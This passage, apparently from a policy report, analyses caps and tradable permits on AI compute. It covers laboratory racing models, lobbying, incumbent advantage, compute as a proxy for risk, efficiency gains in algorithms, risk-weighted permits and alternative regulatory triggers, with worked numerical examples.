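With Gan's values of 0.25% for r, 0.075 for κ and one-half for π, this is 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%. If all three laboratories arrived a month earlier, each would gain only the 0.25%, because their chances of winning would not change. About 91% of what a laboratory would pay for a month's head start is therefore money it expects to take from its rivals, so the highest bidder in a permit market may be the laboratory that can take the most from the others.

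Each laboratory also ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. The next table gives Gan's results when laboratories race and when a common rule sets the same research share for all of them.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Time to very advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
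| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row mostly reflects Gan's assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chooses κ so that racing laboratories spend half of their compute on research. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, on average. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the prize accounts for 44%.

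Unlike the common rule, which limits research, a permit market for all compute limits only the total, so laboratories could still race by moving compute from customers to research. A single laboratory that slows down voluntarily achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

In Gan's model, two laboratories race less than three, with a research share of 11%. The model assumes that each laboratory's compute stays the same when the number of laboratories changes. In a permit market, the remaining laboratories would get the compute of one that left, so the result does not show that letting one laboratory buy out another's permits would reduce racing.

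Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would slow down without any regulation. Each firm can change its speed at any time, within a range from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. While the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

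If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. The result depends on how the risk of disaster, λ, compares with these two amounts:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing at all times is not.

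For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, which is between them, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races. An enforced compute limit could help most in this middle range, because neither firm would have to trust the other. Below that range, each firm would have a reason to race whatever it expected the other to do, and the limit would depend entirely on audits and fines.

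Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model for a while before deploying it. In the middle range, pacing can break down if this delay is too long, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. A public permit registry might reduce this problem, since rivals would see a firm buying permits for a large project. However, A could also see from the registry how badly B needed permits.

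A permit price also makes compute more expensive, which affects how much laboratories spend on safety. Gan cites earlier work in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. When all competitors are alike, a higher price for compute improves safety only if performance increases faster than safety as spending grows. Otherwise, the higher price makes a disaster more likely.

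According to the same work, a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the chance of disaster as small as the government wants. But subsidizing a competitor that is only slightly more worried about safety than the others often makes everyone less safe. Christoph's proposal could have the same problem, because it would give developers with better safeguards a discount by letting them use more compute per permit.

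### Caps also favor incumbents

Fixed caps prevent A from buying B's cap, which may be an advantage when market power and racing are concerns, but the firms will try to influence whoever sets the caps. In the running example, raising a firm's cap from 3 to 7 is worth 28 to A and 12 to B, so both have good reason to lobby. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a government-led slowdown warn that it could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

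Free permits also give firms a reason to lobby, since at a price of 5, four extra permits are worth 20 to either firm. Chavez and Stranlund expect firms to demand permits in proportion to their past pollution and to call any other allocation unfair. An auction would remove the reason to lobby over individual shares, although firms could still lobby for a higher total or for exemptions.

Lobbying does more damage under caps, because firms cannot trade to correct a bad allocation. If B persuades the regulator to give it 7 units and A only 3, the total value under caps is 63. With permits, A would buy some of B's units. Even if A used its market power to keep the price down, it would end up with 5.67 units, and the total value would be 77.2.

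Caps also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose a third firm enters after the regulator has divided all 10 units between A and B, and an extra unit is worth 10 − q to it when it holds q units. With caps of 7 for A and 3 for B, the newcomer gets nothing. In a competitive permit market, it would buy 3.33 units at a price of 6.67 each, and the total value would rise from 79 to 87.3. If A gained 2 from each unit it kept from its rivals, the newcomer would still buy 2.67 units.

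The regulator could reserve some compute for future entrants, but if it reserved 2 units, A and B would lose at least 11 in value for as long as nobody used them. Without a reserve, a newcomer would have a cap of zero and its first unit would be worth 10, so the regulator would have to audit it with a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.33 under a competitive permit market.

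## Whether the amount of compute measures risk

A regulator that limits compute wants to prevent harm. It uses compute as a proxy because it can estimate compute in advance, which it can't do for harm. The proxy depends on three links:

- More compute has to make AI models more capable.
- More capable models have to be more dangerous, meaning that they could do more damage if people misused them or lost control of them.
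- More dangerous models have to cause more harm on average, which also depends on who uses them and how well others can protect themselves.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the proxy but describe a similar chain and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the links is perfect. Each imperfect link weakens the correlation between compute and harm. If the correlation at each of three links were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

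### From compute to capability

The best-known evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. Smaller errors usually mean better performance on practical tasks, but Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly.

They also list practical advantages of measuring compute. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. With a given algorithm, a developer can't reduce compute without making its model worse, but it might be able to lower the model's score on a particular test without doing so.

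Sara Hooker reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her, the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler reply that regulators only need a threshold to identify which models to examine more closely. This reply does not support a compute limit, which relies on compute as a proxy for risk more heavily than they recommend. They argue that compute alone should generally not decide which restrictions a model ends up facing, although they accept precautionary restrictions that a regulator can lift later.

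Newer evidence supports using compute as a proxy for capability among the best models, but much less so among the rest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates that a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, but only 32% of the differences in scores among all 809. Among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. A strict limit might therefore push firms toward smaller models, where compute predicts capability poorly.

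The link between compute and capability can also fail at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers everything after it. From late 2024, they found ways to make reinforcement learning far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data.

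Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception, because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of their training compute. The comparison also covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to that run are included. This increase would have counted toward a limit on a firm's total compute but not toward a limit on single training runs.

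Developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute for each answer, for example by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of the reverse trade, in which a developer uses 10 to 100 times as much training compute to cut inference compute by nine-tenths.

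If an aggregate limit counts both training and inference, firms can't evade it by moving compute from one to the other. But it gives little protection against a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run. A firm that owned such a model could run it with a tiny share of the permits.

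Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, further weakens the link between compute and risk. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, firm B in the running example could use about 0.2 units to copy most of what A achieved with 7. Today's models may not compress as well. Distillation also depends on someone first training the larger model, so a limit that holds back the leading firm also holds back its imitators. But once the leader has trained a more capable model, others can follow with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will become widely available in less than a year.

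### From capability to harm

More capable models can help attackers do more, such as break into computer systems. People also rely more on these models, so failures have larger consequences, but the models may fail less often. Heim and Koessler write that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger, so it is uncertain whether more compute raises or lowers the risk from accidents.

Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. A count of operations measures none of these. Two firms could train identical models with the same compute and still pose different risks, because one sells access to anyone and the other screens its customers.

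*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, and that direct estimates of risk would be best if they were reliable. Other industries have such estimates. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a one-in-10,000 risk of death per year. AI regulators have no comparable record of accidents to work from.

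### How a constant limit loosens

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute adjusts for this:

effective compute = efficiency gain × compute

The efficiency gain compares current methods with those of a chosen starting year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a constant limit L allows effective compute of L × g^t after t years. After two years, that is nine times the original amount if efficiency triples each year, and 36 times if it grows sixfold each year.

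Researchers disagree widely about g. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and assumed that

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this factor is about 6. But the only data available for estimating k came from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The second generation alone implies a factor of 4, and the third a factor of 20.

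*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a factor of about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later models reach a level that earlier models have reached. It finds factors of 16 to 60, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

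| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Range of uncertainty | Effective compute after two years, as a multiple of a constant limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | – | 4 to 36 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | – | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 36 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 100 |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 400 |

The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish their training compute and partly because models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. Developers may also tune models to score well on tests without making them equally useful elsewhere. Distillation adds to the measured gain because the estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

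A limit might also loosen far more slowly than the table suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without individual innovations. The innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold at small scales, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023. They attribute most of the remaining gain to the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit grows with compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that gains that don't depend on scale came to only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9% a year. If a limit kept firms from scaling up and only such gains remained, effective compute would rise by about 19% in two years.

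That estimate is probably too low. A new design could still bring a sudden gain at a fixed amount of compute, as the Transformer did. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23. The experiments also left out improvements in post-training. Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and better data may be the reason.

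A fixed limit on training compute would slow AI development even if better algorithms loosened it over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. If training compute stayed constant, effective compute would grow only ninefold in two years.

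To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to divide the limit by g every year. In the running example, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient and the firms value the resulting work as before. If the limit stays at 10 units, it now allows 30 units of effective compute, more than the 20 that the firms would use without a limit. If the regulator cuts the limit to 3.33 units, effective compute stays at 10, but each permit now covers three times as much work, so its price rises from 5 to 15. With a fine of 20, the required audit probability rises from 0.25 to 0.75. After another year of threefold progress, the price would be 45, and no audit rate would be high enough unless the fine rose too. The law could prevent this by tying the fine to the permit price.

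Progress in algorithms also makes saved permits more powerful. A permit saved for two years would achieve as much as nine permits used when it was issued. A regulator that lowers the limit to offset better algorithms should therefore let permits expire or reduce the compute each one covers over time.

Better algorithms also make small hidden clusters more useful. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities would need about two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year for two years, the same cluster could match the result of that run in less than three months. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that any pause of more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research into better algorithms. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, but some researchers might move to countries that refuse to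 cooperate.

A regulator may also have reasons to raise the limit, for instance if models of a certain size turn out to be harmless or defenses improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Because estimates of g range from 2 to 20, the panel would have wide discretion, and firms could gain a great deal by influencing it.

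### Effort shifts to what the regulator does not count

Algorithms improve without any regulation, but a limit on compute gives firms another reason to improve them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a workplace version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking, and a fixed salary may work better.

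George Baker showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that a measure can be misleading even if it has always moved together with the goal, because the actions that improve the measure may not serve the goal. Compute and capability rose together for years, but a firm that uses less compute to comply with a limit will not necessarily build less capable models.

Suppose a model's capability equals the square root of compute × research effort, and a unit of either costs 1. The cheapest way for a firm to reach a capability of 10 is to use 10 units of each. If permits raise the cost of a unit of compute to 4, the cheapest mix becomes 5 units of compute and 20 of research. The firm then uses half as much compute for the same capability, but its costs double from 20 to 40. In practice it would probably settle for a somewhat weaker model, though capability would fall by less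 than compute.

How easily firms can make this switch depends on what the limit covers. Research into algorithms takes compute too. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference. A limit on training runs alone would leave those experiments unrestricted, whereas an aggregate limit on all compute would constrain them too. Firms could still shift effort to better data, distillation or ideas that they can test with little compute.

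Limits on compute may also reduce safety work, because a firm short of compute will give up the uses worth least to it, and these may include tests that mainly protect other people. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that a regulator should not make the incentive to save compute too strong unless it can also protect the tasks it cannot measure. One way is to exempt compute used for safety tests, but the regulator would then have to verify that firms label their compute correctly, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier.

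### When a unit is riskier at one firm than at another

Permits limit total compute, so trading them cannot change the total if every firm obeys. Trading can still change the harm if a unit of compute is more dangerous at one firm than at another.

Suppose the harm from each firm equals the square of its compute use, because a firm with a lot of compute can build especially dangerous models. With 5 units each, A and B cause harm of 25 + 25 = 50. After A buys two permits from B, harm is 49 + 9 = 58. The trade adds 4 to the firms' value and 8 to the harm, so it benefits society only if a unit of harm matters less than half as much as a unit of value.

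Trade reduces harm under other assumptions. If A is careful enough to cause half as much harm as B would with the same compute, trade cuts total harm from 37.5 to 33.5. In this example, trade lowers the total whenever A is less than two-thirds as harmful as B at the same level of use. Trade can also help if the danger comes from the number of firms that can build a certain kind of model. If building one takes 4 units, both firms can do it under equal caps, but only A can after trading.

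Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth, and nobody can infer it from permit bids, because the highest bidder may be careful or reckless.

**Ceilings on holdings**, the position limits of the previous section, are the simplest remedy if the danger comes from concentration. In the example with squared harm, if society weighs a unit of harm the same as a unit of value, the best division is 5.67 units for A and 4.33 for B. The regulator can achieve this by limiting each firm to 5.67 permits.

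| Rule | A uses | B uses | Value to both firms | Harm | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 5 | 5 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Permits with a ceiling of 5.67 | 5.67 | 4.33 | 77.2 | 50.9 | 26.3 |
| Permits without a ceiling | 7 | 3 | 79 | 58 | 21 |

The ceiling is only slightly better than equal caps, and it removes some of the enforcement advantage of permits. Permits trade at 3.67, but another unit is worth 6.33 to firm A, which the ceiling prevents from buying it. The regulator therefore has to audit firm A with a probability of about 0.32, while 0.18 is enough for firm B.

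**Trading ratios** fit a different case, where a unit of compute does more harm at one firm than at another, however much each firm uses. If each unit does harm of 1 at firm B and 1.5 at firm A, the regulator can require A to buy 1.5 permits from B for each extra unit it uses. If both firms start with 5 permits, A ends up using 5.77 units and B uses 3.85. Harm stays at 12.5, and the value to the firms rises from 75 to about 76. One-for-one trading would raise the value to 79, but harm would rise to 13.5.

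A fixed ratio does not work if harm rises with the square of a firm's compute. When both firms use 5 units, another unit does the same harm at either firm, but when A uses 7 and the other firm uses 3, another unit does more than twice as much harm at A. The regulator would have to change the ratio with every sale.

Regulators would also struggle to choose the ratio. They could base it on how much capability each firm gets from a unit of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But efficiency varies more than 40-fold between models from the same developer, so a single ratio for each firm would be wrong for many of its models. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its use of synthetic data, which Epoch AI cites to explain the efficiency of the company's small Phi models. A firm could lower its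 measured efficiency by adding wasteful training runs, although it would have to use permits for them.

Christoph proposes risk-weighted permits, which work like trading ratios that depend on independent evaluations. He compares them with rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. He acknowledges that bank regulators also have to weigh how well they can measure risk against how easily banks can manipulate the measure.

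The weights address the problem of careful and careless buyers more directly than a ceiling does, and they reward firms for becoming safer. But they also make a favorable evaluation very valuable to a firm. In the earlier example with weighted permits, A needs two permits per unit, buys them at 4.4 each, uses 3.2 units and gains about 5.1. If A persuaded the evaluators to lower its weight to one, the permit price would rise to 5, but A would use 7 units and gain 24.5. The lower weight is therefore worth about 19 to A in every period, whether or not A is actually safer. By comparison, using one unit of compute without permits would save A only 8.8.

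Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to underestimate risk. Compute limits based on risk evaluations would create the same incentive. A regulator could pay the evaluators itself, keep the tests secret and recheck some evaluations, but these checks would cost money, and the usual audits of compute use would not replace them.

Timing is another difficulty, because a firm needs its permits before it trains a model, but evaluators can test the model only afterward. They would have to base the risk weight on the firm's earlier models and its general safeguards. If the new model turned out to be riskier, the regulator could demand more permits, but it could not undo the training run.

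### Other triggers for regulation

A regulator could base its rules on something closer to harm instead of correcting the compute proxy with ceilings and weights. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that regulators can measure training compute reliably but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while statistics on how people use a model may reflect risk well but are difficult to collect. The most common proposals also differ in when the information becomes available.

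| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Only loosely related to harm |
| Effective compute | Before training, if developers reveal their methods | Very uncertain estimates of efficiency |
| Capability | During or after training | Incomplete tests that firms can influence |
| Estimated risk | After capability tests | Estimates that are still unreliable |
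| Size or research spending of a company | Before training | Misses small companies with efficient methods |

Measuring effective compute would keep the limit from loosening as algorithms improve, because a firm that found a better algorithm would need more permits to use it. But the regulator would have to know each firm's algorithms, and firms would have a reason to hide their best ones. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure.

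A capability threshold applies when a model can do something specific, such as give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. Capability thresholds avoid restricting large but harmless models, and they also cover small dangerous ones if somebody tests them. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against using tests as the main threshold, because they cannot account for every risk of an advanced model.

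Tests after training may also come too late. Barnett notes that the files that make up the best openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a test revealed that a model was catastrophically dangerous, the developer could delete it but might be unable to prove that no copies remained. This is a strong argument for a limit that applies before training when the dangers are most serious, even if compute is a crude proxy for risk. Tests after training are more suitable for dangers that a company can control through access rules and monitoring.

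Regulators could apply such controls when people use a model. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Users who can modify a model can remove safeguards built into it.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* also discusses thresholds for organizations rather than models. A regulator might supervise every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. The rules would cover the company's experiments, data, internal use of models and security, and the company could not escape them by replacing compute with better algorithms. A spending threshold would stay focused on large companies as compute becomes cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every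 two years, so a fixed compute threshold gradually applies to smaller developers.

Company-wide supervision and capability thresholds do not set a quantity that firms could trade, but they can work alongside a compute limit. For example, a company might have to pass certain tests before using its whole cap or buying more permits. A company could stay below a spending threshold by moving its research to affiliates, so the regulator would have to count their spending together, as the American export rule does with linked data centers.
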